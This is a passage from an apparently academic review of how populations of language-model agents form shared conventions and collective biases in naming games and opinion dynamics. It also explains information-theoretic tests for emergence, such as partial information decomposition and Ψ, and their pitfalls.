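The charge eliminated the bands at both settings where all ten runs had formed them. It worked less well when defectors learned very slowly. With rates of 0.2 and 0.00625, it recovered about 59% of the lost welfare, and eight of ten runs still had bands.

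Even where the charge worked best, agents that had learned for 200 episodes did about as well as agents that moved at random. Zhang and Zhao estimate that no pattern of movement could raise welfare by more than about 165 above the random level of 2,199, so there was little room to do better.

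## Language models that settle on a shared name

The cooperators and defectors on the ring learned by adjusting tables of estimates over thousands of decisions. A language model can adapt during a game without further training, because the text it reads before answering includes the game's recent history. In the naming game, this adaptation is enough for a whole population of models to agree on a word.

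Luc Steels introduced the naming game in 1995 to study how a population could build a shared vocabulary with nobody in charge. In one version for language models, two randomly chosen agents each pick a word from a short list without knowing the other's choice. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50. Each agent then sees what the other picked and remembers its last five encounters. Agents get no reward for agreement across the whole population.

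Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran this game with three generations of Meta's Llama models and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each population consisted of 24 copies of one model, choosing among ten letters. The prompt described a game between two players and never mentioned a population. Each prompt listed the letters in random order so that no letter could benefit from its position.

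Most early encounters failed, and several letters were about equally common. Then all the agents settled on one letter. Three of the four models reached agreement within 15 rounds of play, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

### Biases that a lone agent does not show

Any letter would serve equally well as the shared name, but some won much more often than others. Sometimes this was because individual agents already favoured the winner. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked "A" on their first move and the population always settled on it, so testing one agent would have been enough to predict the result.

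It would not with a list of ten letters that left out "A". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 had no detectable preference on their first move, yet their populations still favoured particular letters.

Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a game with only two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, and after one encounter the average was 48.7%. Neither rate was statistically distinguishable from an even split. By the third choice the average was 56.3%, and populations went on to favour M.

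The bias comes from how the model responds to mixed histories. An agent that played Q against M, then M against Q, chooses M next 55% of the time. An agent with the opposite history (M against Q, then Q against M) chooses Q only 15% of the time, though this figure would also be 55% if the model treated the letters alike. Testing an agent without a history cannot reveal this difference. Once M is slightly more common, agents match on it more often, and because they nearly always repeat a letter after a match, M becomes even more common.

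Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn established names by adding committed agents, which always played the other letter. The share needed ranged from 2% (a single agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population already used. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the less favoured letter with no committed agents. Earlier experiments had found a threshold of about 25% in groups of people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) likewise found no common threshold among language models. Two models switched names when 20% of agents were committed, five needed at least 30%, and two kept their established name at every share tested.

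### From three agents to a thousand

These experiments compared single agents with groups of about the same size. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) varied the group size from two agents to many thousands. They used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) and eleven pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman", chosen because earlier research had linked them to social biases.

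Asking a language model for every choice would have been too expensive in such large groups, so they built a lookup table for each model and word pair. A remembered encounter can take four forms, since the agent played one of two words and met one of two words. An agent remembers between zero and five encounters, so the number of possible memories is

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

For each memory, Flint and colleagues gave the model the corresponding text and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the two words. Simulated agents then drew their choices from the resulting table of probabilities. In the three cases for which the researchers compared group outcomes in their 2025 preprint, these simulations closely matched games played by the language models themselves.

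In groups of 24, interaction could amplify agents' initial preferences, create a preference where none existed, or reverse one. GPT-4o and Llama agents initially preferred "Mexican" to "American", and their groups settled on "Mexican" more often than expected from that preference alone. Agents of both models were initially neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African". Agents of both models also initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but their groups more often settled on "gay". With Llama, this reversal appeared only in groups of six or more.

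The standard naming game can amplify a fixed bias in its agents, but it cannot create or reverse a bias. The direction of the group's bias also depends on the language model. Given "her" and "his", single agents of all four models behaved almost identically, but groups of Phi-4 and QwQ agents favoured "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents favoured "his".

Larger groups favoured one word more consistently. These are the results for GPT-4o with "White" and "African", among groups that reached agreement:

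| Number of agents | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A couple of lucky matches can fill most of the memories in a group of three with one word, but such accidents largely cancel out in a group of a thousand, where small asymmetries in how the model responds to its memories decide the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White".

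### An equation for memories

Flint and colleagues explained the behaviour of the large groups with a mean-field equation that tracks x_k, the share of agents with memory k. An agent with memory k plays word A with probability q(k). In one unit of time, each agent has one encounter on average.

As in the earlier equation for two options, the share with memory k falls at rate x_k as these agents update their memories. Other encounters create agents with memory k. An agent with memory i meets one with memory j with probability xᵢxⱼ. If P_k(i, j) is the chance that the first agent then has memory k, adding up all the possible meetings gives

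dx_k/dt = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼP_k(i, j) − x_k

The lookup table supplies P_k. After an encounter, an agent adds the two words to its memory and, if it already remembers five encounters, drops the oldest. The agent plays A and its partner plays B with probability q(i)(1 − q(j)). The probabilities of the other three combinations are calculated the same way.

A partner's memory matters only because it sets the partner's chance of playing A, so one can replace q(j) with its population average, a = Σⱼ xⱼq(j), as in other mean-field approximations. But predicting what happens next still requires all 1,365 shares xⱼ, because populations with the same a can have different memories and respond differently to new encounters.

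A simpler case, with a memory of only one encounter, shows how a group can reverse its members' preference. Suppose an agent plays A with probability 0.4 on its first move, repeats its word after a match, and plays A with probability 0.55 after a mismatch. Two agents match on A with probability a² and mismatch with probability 2a(1 − a). After an encounter, the average chance of playing A is therefore

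a² + 0.55 × 2a(1 − a) = a + 0.1a(1 − a)

and so da/dt = 0.1a(1 − a). This is positive whenever both words are in use. A very large population starts with 40% playing A and ends with everyone playing it.

Two agents playing only each other settle on A about 45% of the time and on B about 55%. They match immediately on A with probability 0.16 and on B with probability 0.36. Otherwise they keep trying until they match, and they settle on A in 0.55²/(0.55² + 0.45²), or about 60%, of these cases. The bias towards A after a mismatch is the same in a group of any size, but chance matters less as the group grows. The weaker the bias, the larger the group must be for it to outweigh chance, which may partly explain why the sizes that Flint and colleagues found varied so much.

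### Where large groups end up

With the real lookup tables, nearly all the fixed points that Flint and colleagues found were states of complete agreement, in which every agent remembers five matches on the same word and keeps playing it. To test whether such a state is stable, they calculated whether a small number of agents with other memories would spread or disappear.

Depending on the model and word pair, agreement is stable either only on the favoured word or on both words. When both are stable, the outcome depends on the population's initial state. According to calculations in the preprint, this is the case for GPT-4o with "White" and "African". A large population that already agreed on "White" would keep using it, but one that starts with empty memories ends up with "African". For Llama, only agreement on "African" is stable.

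Large populations of Llama also never agreed on a word when the choice was between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". For "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, so both remain in use.

A lone agent's first choice is therefore a poor guide to what a large group will choose. The mean-field equation predicts large groups well but small ones badly. It predicts that GPT-4o agents starting with empty memories will always settle on "African", which is correct for groups of 1,000 but wrong about 40% of the time for groups of three. The lone agent's even odds are a closer estimate for groups of three.

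The lookup tables come from questioning one model at a time, with an invented history in each prompt. This is like adding staged rioters to find a person's threshold, and for the same reason the behaviour of a large group is not emergent in Broad's sense.

### Whether the models already know the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the training data of language models probably includes descriptions of games like this one. Agents might then agree because they are reproducing known results, in which case we would learn little from their agreement about how conventions arise.

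To test this, Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules from Ashery and colleagues' prompt, ten times each, and asked whether the game resembled anything in social science, what to do after a match, and how play would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that repeating a successful word was the best move. They were less reliable at predicting that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg doubted that disguising the words would help, since a model could still identify the game from its structure. A game absent from the models' training data would be a better test, but it would need to be relevant to human behaviour.

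They also objected that the simulation's code made agreement trivial, because agents that matched kept only the matching word. This objection does not apply to Flint and colleagues' later simulations, where a match only adds an entry to the agent's memory and most populations still reach agreement.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli asked several models whether the prompt described one opponent or a population, and every answer was that it described one opponent. Always repeating the first successful word is sensible against one opponent, but in a population it would leave different pairs stuck on different words. To reach agreement, agents have to respond to what later partners play.

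They also argue that an agent just following a script for coordination games would stick to an established name, but committed minorities can overturn one and some Llama populations abandon it without any outside pressure. Knowing the game also does not explain why a population of initially neutral agents favours M over Q.

The reply is convincing about collective bias, but less so about whether agreement always arises through interaction. In the 2026 benchmark, six models had already agreed after 50 encounters, the earliest point at which the test could detect agreement. For the five whose records survived, agents matched on the same name in all of the first twenty encounters, whereas two agents choosing at random from the ten names would have matched only a tenth of the time. These agents agreed from the start because they shared a preference for that name, so for such models the choice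 of a lone agent does predict that of the group.

Where the agents' habits come from matters if researchers want to use these populations as stand-ins for people, but it matters much less for predicting the group's behaviour. Given an accurate table of responses, Flint and colleagues' equation gives the same answer whether a model learned from game theory textbooks to repeat successful words or picked up the habit some other way. In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that researchers should study what models bring from training together with how they affect one another.

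### Fixed partners

The equation assumes that any agent can meet any other, that all agents use the same model, and that there are only two words. Later studies have relaxed each of these assumptions.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the same lookup tables but placed the agents on networks, where each could meet only its neighbours. In 40 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, the word that won most runs under full mixing also won most runs on every network. Two of the exceptions were GPT-4o pairs in which the network changed the winner. With "she" and "he", "she" won 95% of runs among 1,000 fully mixed agents and all runs in larger groups. When each agent had four random neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and 100% with 100,000. The effect gets stronger as the population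 grows, so it is not a finite-size effect.

The remaining exceptions were the two Llama pairs on which fully mixed populations had failed to agree. With four fixed neighbours each, agents always agreed on either "old" or "young". Agreement disappeared when Passaro and colleagues reshuffled everyone's neighbours before each encounter, so the agents had to keep the same four neighbours. Neighbours who meet repeatedly develop related memories, and an equation for the overall share of agents with each memory leaves out this relationship. Pair approximation corrected a similar omission for cooperation on networks. On the other pair, "less" and "more", agents with fixed neighbours still failed to agree, except in about 10% of runs with 1,000 agents.

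On a network, the position of committed agents also matters. On the most uneven network, where a few agents had many neighbours, a typical takeover needed 3% of the population if the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they held the least-connected positions. Under full mixing all agents are equally connected, so experiments with full mixing cannot show the danger of a small, well-connected minority. Even randomly placed minorities usually needed fewer members on a network than under full mixing, although the opposite was true for the words that Llama favoured.

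### Mixed models and more words

In Minegishi, Feng and colleagues' *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), large, medium and small models from the same family played together. One population, for example, had eight agents each of Anthropic's Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each model had its own meaningless five-letter label, which filled all 20 places in its agents' memories at the start. At each step, one agent chose a label and another added it to its memory. The prompt did not mention agreement as a goal or offer a reward for it.

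In all seven families, populations most often adopted the label of the most capable model. When only two models played, the stronger one won 67% to 83% of games in the four families tested. Three models of similar size from different families won 39%, 36% and 25% of their games, with no clear leader.

Minegishi and colleagues described this with one extra number per model. Let x_k be the average chance of choosing label k, and w_k the strength of the model that started with it. Then

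dx_k/dt = x_k(w_k x_k − Σₗ wₗxₗ²)

A label spreads faster if it is already common and if a stronger model introduced it. The estimated strengths of three sizes of Google's Gemma 4, from largest to smallest, were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. If the labels start out equally common, the equation predicts that the largest model's label will always win. In the experiments, which had only 24 agents, that label won 78% of the time. The difference is not surprising, since chance can lead such a small group to settle on another label. If every model had the average strength instead, the equation would predict a permanent three-way tie.

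Minegishi and colleagues estimated these strengths from the games they were trying to explain, so the equation summarises those games more than it independently predicts them. They interpret a high strength as a tendency to choose the most common label in memory at a rate above its share of that memory. A model that does this keeps repeating its own label for longer when others disagree.

Allowing many words makes it harder to keep track of every memory. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, used a pool of 10,000 words and replaced the full table with two measured rates. In their game, a speaker proposes a word and the listener answers yes or no. After a yes, both agents discard all their other words. After a no, the listener adds the word to its list if it is not already there. Let π be the chance of a yes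 to a word the listener already has, and φ the chance of a yes to a new one. Their mean-field theory predicts that when two words remain, the population will move towards agreement if

3π − 2φ > 1

A listener that never accepts new words therefore needs to accept familiar ones more than a third of the time.

The condition does not predict how long agreement will take. Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At the lowest temperature tested, Microsoft's Phi-3 accepted familiar words about 75% of the time and new ones almost never. These rates easily satisfy the condition, but 150 agents had still not agreed after 175,000 encounters. Each agent had collected about 30 words, so the population was far from the two-word stage that the condition describes.

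### Groups in which everyone sees everyone

In the naming games above, no agent has information about the whole population. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied agents that see every other agent's current opinion before choosing between two opinions, with no reason to prefer either. They found that for a given model, agreement does not emerge in groups above a critical size.

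Let m be the share holding one opinion minus the share holding the other. An agent chooses the first opinion with probability ½[1 + tanh(βm)], where β measures how strongly it follows the majority. The mean-field equation is then

dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m

An even split is stable if β is below 1. Above 1 it is unstable, and a majority for either opinion can sustain itself.

Group size does not appear in this equation, so, as *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) points out, a critical size can exist only if β falls below 1 as agents see more opinions. Unlike in the cichlid schools, the agents' own responses change with group size, which suggests a limit on how well they perceive a majority in a long list of opinions. Measuring β in one group does not show where that limit lies. GPT-4o had a β of about 7, compared with 1.9 for a DeepSeek model, yet GPT-4o stopped reaching agreement at a smaller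 group size. The review *Opinion dynamics* notes that recent models have reached agreement in groups larger than the 150 to 250 people typical of informal human groups.

Full information also allows a group to hold an opinion that its members would not choose by themselves. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions on which models often had a preference. It added a bias h to the formula, replacing βm with β(m + h). If β is 2, agreement on the disfavoured opinion remains stable for any bias up to about 0.27. At that bias, an agent whose peers are evenly divided chooses its favoured opinion about 74% of the time.

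For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can be trapped in this way. One pair was about classifying people by gender self-identification or by biological sex. Groups of 50 that started evenly divided consistently settled on self-identification, but when 90% of members started with biological sex, almost all groups kept that view. De Marzo and colleagues could also change a group's view by adding 35 agents with a fixed opposing opinion. The group kept its new view after they removed those agents, even though none of its members had the earlier discussion in memory.

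## Measuring emergence in a group of language models

The studies of naming games tested language models alone and then observed groups of them. Another approach needs only a record of the group. It uses information theory to test whether the agents' states together predict the group's future in a way that no single agent's state does.

Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If Y is the result of that toss and X is a report of it that is always correct, I(X; Y) is 1 bit. If the report is correct 90% of the time, I(X; Y) is about 0.53 bits. If X is instead the toss of a different coin, I(X; Y) is 0 bits.

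With two sources, X₁ and X₂, a single number can hide very different situations. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, therefore proposed partial information decomposition, which splits what the sources tell us about Y into four parts. Each source may have unique information (Un₁ and Un₂). Redundant information (Red) is available from either source, and synergistic information (Syn) only from both together:

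I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

The clearest case of synergy is the exclusive-or. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and Y is whether they differ. Seeing only one coin leaves both values of Y equally likely. Each coin alone therefore gives 0 bits about Y, but the two together give 1 bit, all of it synergy. If the two sources were instead copies of one accurate report of Y, the whole bit would be redundant.

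### Three equations and four unknowns

The exclusive-or is easy because the individual amounts are zero, which forces Red, Un₁ and Un₂ to be zero too. The individual amounts usually aren't zero, and then three equations can't determine four unknowns, so one of the parts needs a separate definition.

Suppose Y is whether two coins both land heads. Each coin gives 0.31 bits about Y, and the two together give 0.81. A popular rule, minimum mutual information, sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which makes redundancy 0.31 and synergy 0.50. If one instead insists that two independent coins cannot share information, redundancy is 0 and synergy is 0.19. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) works through a third definition, in which synergy is the most one could disclose about Y while keeping each coin's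 result secret, and gets 0.31.

Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches and no consensus in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*. The disagreement began with Williams and Beer's own measure of redundancy. If Y is the pair of results from two independent tosses of a fair coin, each result gives 1 bit about Y and both give 2, so one would expect each result's bit to be unique. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) objects that Williams and Beer's measure counts 1 bit as redundant. By the equations above, this leaves no unique information and produces 1 bit of spurious synergy. Minimum mutual information gives the same answer.

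We can require a measure to get this case right, but *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that, with three or more sources, no such measure can also satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms and keep every part non-negative.

### A test that avoids the choice

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, proposed a test of emergence that needs no particular definition of redundancy, only some general properties. One first chooses a macro variable V that depends on the agents' current states, such as their total or their majority choice. Then one calculates

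Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(each part now; V later)

A positive Ψ means that V has more information about its own future than the parts do when their individual amounts are added up. Since V is computed from the parts, the parts jointly have all the information that V has about its future. Any of this information that isn't synergistic is available from at least one part alone, so subtracting the sum removes it at least once. A positive remainder must therefore come from synergy.

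Rosas and colleagues give the example of a row of coins tossed afresh each round, except that the number of heads has a 90% chance of staying even if it was even, or odd if it was odd. No single coin helps predict the next round, but whether the number of heads is even predicts whether it will be even next time, and Ψ is 0.53 bits. They also tried the test on the Game of Life, starting with two moving patterns on a collision course. Taking V to be the types of pattern on the board, they found a Ψ of 0.58.

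This kind of emergence concerns prediction and is distinct from both weak and strong emergence. Anyone who knows the state of every coin can calculate V.

A negative Ψ is inconclusive, because the sum it subtracts can count the same information many times. Suppose each of ten agents holds a copy of one shared coin and also a private coin. V records the shared coin and the parity (even or odd) of the number of heads among the private coins, and both carry over to the next round. V then predicts 2 bits of its future. Each agent alone predicts only the shared bit, so the sum is 10 and Ψ is −8, even though the parity bit is purely synergistic.

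Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, calculated Ψ for schools of ten ayu, a Japanese river fish, with the centre of the school as V. The average was −0.01. The sum had subtracted the information common to all ten fish ten times instead of once, and adding it back nine times raised the average to 0.98. In simulated flocks, uncorrected Ψ was highest when the birds moderately avoided one another, but fully corrected Ψ was highest in rigid flocks with no avoidance.

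The correction again requires choosing a redundancy measure. Sas and colleagues used minimum mutual information, which treats all the information from ten equally informative fish as shared, even when they are informative about different things. A positive corrected value is therefore weaker evidence of emergence than a positive Ψ.

### Ten models and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these ideas to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. All the agents then hear only that their sum is "too high" or "too low". They never see one another's guesses and don't know how many other agents there are.

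Agents that all behave the same way usually cannot win. If everyone says 8, the total is 80, and if everyone says 9, it is 90, so they cannot reach a target of 84. Some agents have to change their numbers while others keep theirs.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. In the plain condition, agents received an explanation of the game and a recommendation to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. In the third condition, agents received personas along with instructions to think about what others might guess, consider what roles they might be playing, and adjust their own guess to complement the group.

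Each agent's state was its guess minus a tenth of the target, and V was the group's total error. Riedl sorted both into two categories, high and low, because the games were short and more categories would have left too little data in each.

Short records seriously bias estimates of mutual information. After N observations, two unrelated variables with a and b possible values will appear to share about (a − 1)(b − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. After ten rounds, this bias is 0.07 bits between one agent and the group's error, and about 0.65 bits between a pair of agents and their joint next move. It lowers Ψ by about 0.65 bits, because the formula adds one term with the 0.07-bit bias and subtracts ten.

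To control for this, Riedl recalculated every measure on shuffled versions of each game. One kind of shuffle rearranged the rounds in blocks of two. Another swapped guesses among agents within each round, which erases any lasting roles. Riedl also removed steady trends from each agent's guesses, corrected the estimates for small samples in two ways, and subtracted the typical shuffled value from the real one.

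The three main tests gave these results:

| | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ψ is above its shuffled level | p = 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 10⁻⁶ | p = 0.02 |
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs of agents | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' guesses predict the group's next error | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p = 10⁻¹⁴ |

The effect in the first row is small, even though the result looks overwhelming. About 3.5% of individual groups had a Ψ significantly above chance at the 5% level, which is fewer than chance alone should produce. The median corrected value was 0.07 bits. The evidence supports a slight average tendency towards emergence across hundreds of groups, but it is too weak to call any particular group emergent.

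The second row shows how much two agents' current guesses together predict about their next guesses that neither predicts alone. Many more groups pass this test individually. But this synergy was least common among agents told to think about others, which one would not expect if that instruction turned them into a collective.

Riedl's case for the instruction rests mainly on the third row. Only with the instruction did the guesses of three agents predict where the group was heading. However, three agents predicted this no better than the best pair among them, so the extra predictability does not come from a three-way relationship. Riedl compares it to mean-field coupling in physics, because the agents receive information only about the total and adjust to it. A description in terms of a shared signal might therefore work quite well in the condition that Riedl considers most collective.

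Agents with personas also differed more consistently from one another, with some usually guessing high and others low. Those also told to think about others differed most, which is less surprising given that their prompt included an instruction to look for roles and complement the group. No group received that instruction without personas, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the instruction from that of the personas.

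### Synergy, redundancy and success

None of this changed how often the groups won. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

Riedl then looked for a link between synergy and success, using only the first ten rounds of each game. Groups that win stop playing, so comparing whole games would give the losers more time to develop synergy. About 23% of groups finished before round ten, and Riedl weighted the remaining ones to compensate. The product of synergy and redundancy predicted success (β = 0.24, p = 0.014), although neither did alone. In a model of this kind, one extra unit of redundancy multiplies the odds ratio associated with synergy by e^0.24, or about 1.27.

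Riedl interprets the results as showing that a group needs redundancy to keep its members working towards the same goal and synergy to make their contributions complementary. That is plausible for this game, where all agents must respond to the feedback but not all in the same way. But Riedl randomised the prompts, not the amount of synergy, and a p-value of 0.014 is not very strong evidence in a paper with so many tests. A separate analysis of whether the third prompt raised success by increasing synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

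Four other models, tested with 100 groups per condition, gave mixed results. Personas raised the success rate in all four. Adding the instruction to think about others then lowered it from 71% to 58% for Qwen3 and from 14% to 5.5% for the small Llama 3.1 8B, and changed it little for the other two. Qwen3 agents sometimes got stuck repeating the same reasoning. After learning that 8 was too low and 9 too high, an agent would reread the rules looking for a whole number in between, when in fact the others had changed their guesses.

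The tests did not always agree. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the highest success rates of the four models, combining the p-values of all groups gave no evidence of a positive Ψ (p = 0.66), but the corrected Ψ values were clearly above zero in both conditions with personas.

### Coins that ignore each other

A bigger worry is that agents can pass these tests without interacting at all. Put two coins on a table, and in each round turn each one over with a probability of 10%, independently of the other. Nobody would call this a collective. Its Ψ depends on which macro variable one picks:

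| Macro variable V | What V predicts about itself | What the two coins predict separately | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first coin | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| The number of heads | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Whether the coins match | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |

The mathematics is right. Whether the coins match depends on both of them and can't be determined from either alone, and it tends to persist because each coin tends to stay on the same side. None of this requires the coins to influence each other. Riedl's macro variable, the group's total error, resembles the number of heads, since both are sums over the members.

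The test for synergy between pairs does even worse. Its target is the pair's joint future, which for these coins is nearly the case that Williams and Beer's measure gets wrong. It assigns the coins 0.53 bits of synergy. Riedl repeated the analysis with minimum mutual information, calling this more conservative because it tends to overstate redundancy. But the equations imply that it is less conservative, because for given values of the mutual information, every extra bit of redundancy adds a bit of synergy.

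Whether a comparison with shuffled data catches this depends on how the data are shuffled. Riedl's appendix describes moving blocks of two rounds for all agents together. That breaks half of the links between one round and the next, including each agent's links with its own past. In a long record of the two coins, this shuffle would reduce the pair's synergy from 0.53 to 0.14 and Ψ for the number of heads from 0.16 to 0.05, so both real values would still look well above chance. A better control would shift each agent's record in time by a different amount, which would preserve the agent's habits and remove only its connection with the others.

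Riedl also tried a stricter control, subtracting the behaviour of a simulated agent that mechanically follows the feedback. This removes behaviour the agents share, but not an individual agent's habit of staying high or low. Ψ remained above zero overall. When Riedl tested pairs using three categories instead of two, the stricter control reversed the earlier pattern. Only agents told to think about others showed synergy (p = 0.025). With steady trends removed instead, the other two conditions had shown synergy and this one had not (p = 0.99).

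The experiment finds structure over time that shuffling destroys. It is still uncertain how much of that structure comes from agents adapting to one another through the only channel they have.

### Effective information

Ψ depends on the states that a group happened to visit. In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues used a different measure, effective information. It is the mutual information between a system's current state and its next state when one sets the system to each of its possible states equally often.

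Consider a group with four states. From A, B or C it moves to one of those three at random, and from D it always stays at D. If one sets the four states equally often, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing that the group started at D removes all of it. Knowing that it started at A, B or C leaves three possibilities, or 1.58 bits. Effective information is therefore

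2 − ¾ × 1.58 = 0.81 bits

If we merge A, B and C into one state, M, the group stays in whichever state it starts in, M or D, so effective information is 1 bit. That is 0.19 bits more than in the finer description, a gain Hoel calls causal emergence. On this view, the details within M are noise, so leaving them out gives a more precise account of causes and effects.

But the gain comes from a change in the interventions. In either description, the next state depends only on whether the group started at D. Setting the four states equally often starts the group at D a quarter of the time, while setting the two states equally often starts it there half the time. Setting D half the time and each of the other three states a sixth of the time gives the four-state description exactly 1 bit of effective information, which removes the two-state description's advantage.

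Rosas and colleagues point out that a macro variable can never predict its own future better than the parts predict theirs if the same distribution of states is used at both levels. They also object that effective information may count transitions the system never makes, and that it requires knowing all the transition probabilities exactly.

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) responds with a revised theory. Each description's score is how reliably a state determines the next one, plus how specific effects are to their causes, minus 1. In the example, the four-state description scores 0.41 and the two-state description scores 1. The score can also be calculated after each merger. Merging only A and B raises it to 0.58, and adding C raises it to 1, so the first merger contributes 0.17 and the second 0.42. Hoel attributes more "emergent complexity" to a system whose gains are spread over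 many such steps.

Hoel still recommends setting all states equally often but says that the revised theory no longer needs this to detect emergence. This holds in the example, where setting D half the time at both levels gives scores of 0.5 and 1. The new score is mutual information divided by the most that a description with that many states could carry. Both descriptions carry 1 bit, but the four-state one could carry 2, so it scores 0.5. The revision has replaced an assumption about interventions with a decision to penalise unused capacity. That is reasonable if one wants an efficient description, but it makes the score harder to interpret as a fact about causes.

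Hoel fairly objects that Ψ relies on mutual information, which depends on how much the recorded behaviour varies. If a population of language models always settles on the same name and never leaves it, there is no variation to predict, so Ψ is zero however strongly the agents influence one another. One has to intervene to measure that influence.

Interventions are easier with language models than with fish, because a researcher can write any history into the prompt. Flint and colleagues did this for all 1,365 possible memories in the naming game. Testing every state of a whole group is much harder. Ten agents choosing numbers from 0 to 50 have about 10¹⁷ possible combinations of guesses, before counting what they remember. Finding the best way to merge states is also hard, since even eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues,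 2023) reviews attempts to find good groupings from data with machine learning.

### Variables that predict themselves

Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth's dynamical independence comes closest to addressing when a population equation is enough. A macro variable is dynamically independent if knowing the states of the parts does not improve predictions of its future beyond what its own past allows. The proportion rioting in Granovetter's well-mixed crowd is dynamically independent, because it makes no difference who is rioting. On the ring where agents follow their neighbours' majority, the share holding one option is not, because positions matter. In a large naming-game population, the share playing a word is not dynamically independent either, but the full list of how many agents have each memory is. A dynamically independent variable need not be interesting, since a variable that never changes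 trivially meets the definition.

Computational closure, which Rosas and others proposed in 2024, applies a similar idea to the steps of a process. A programmer can predict what a program will do next from the program's own state, without tracking voltages in the chip. The formal definition groups together all pasts that lead to the same predictions, which gives a machine with the fewest states needed for prediction. A macro variable is computationally closed if merging states in the machine for the parts produces the macro variable's machine. The two slowly turning coins, for example, have four states, and merging the two mixed ones leaves a three-state machine that predicts the number of heads as well as the original does. Hoel objects that tests like this identify valid summaries without measuring what the higher level adds. But a valid summary may be enough to decide whether one can safely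 ignore the individual agents.

### Should claims of emergence meet this standard?

Riedl and Rosas argue that AI researchers need a common definition of "synergy". Researchers use the word for interactions inside a neural network, for teams of models that outperform one model, and for people and AIs that do better together than either does alone. Without a common definition, nobody can compare claims of synergy or properly dispute them. A team might beat a single model because one member is very good, because several members catch the same mistakes, or because members hold pieces of information that are useless separately. Riedl and Rosas would reserve the word "emergent" for behaviour that carries synergistic information about an outcome relevant to the task.

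They accept simpler measures, with the decomposition as a guide to what each one captures, because a full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more sources. They ask researchers to report what they took as the parts, the target and the time lag, which measure of redundancy they used, and what their shuffles preserve and destroy. They also ask researchers to try a second measure that could give a different answer, and to run the whole analysis on artificial cases where the answer is known. In one of the recommended cases, two sources each hold only information that the other lacks, so running it would expose the problem with the coins.

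A critic can accept all of that and still reject the definition. Suppose populations of 24 agents settle on the name Q half the time and M half the time, then keep it. The group's name predicts its own future perfectly, but so does each agent's word, so Ψ is 1 − 24 = −23. Synergy really is zero here, because any one agent's word gives all the information there is. On Riedl and Rosas's criterion, an established convention is therefore not emergent, even though agents tested alone may show no preference for the name their group ends up with.

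They could answer that the synergy lies in the path to agreement, before everyone uses the same word. That may be right, and one could check it. But the methods also make different comparisons. Information decomposition compares a group with its own members, measured while they are in the group, when each member's state already reflects what the others did. Most of the naming-game evidence compares a group with agents that have never interacted with others. Under the first comparison, a settled convention is reducible and the two coins are not. The second comparison gives the opposite result in both cases.

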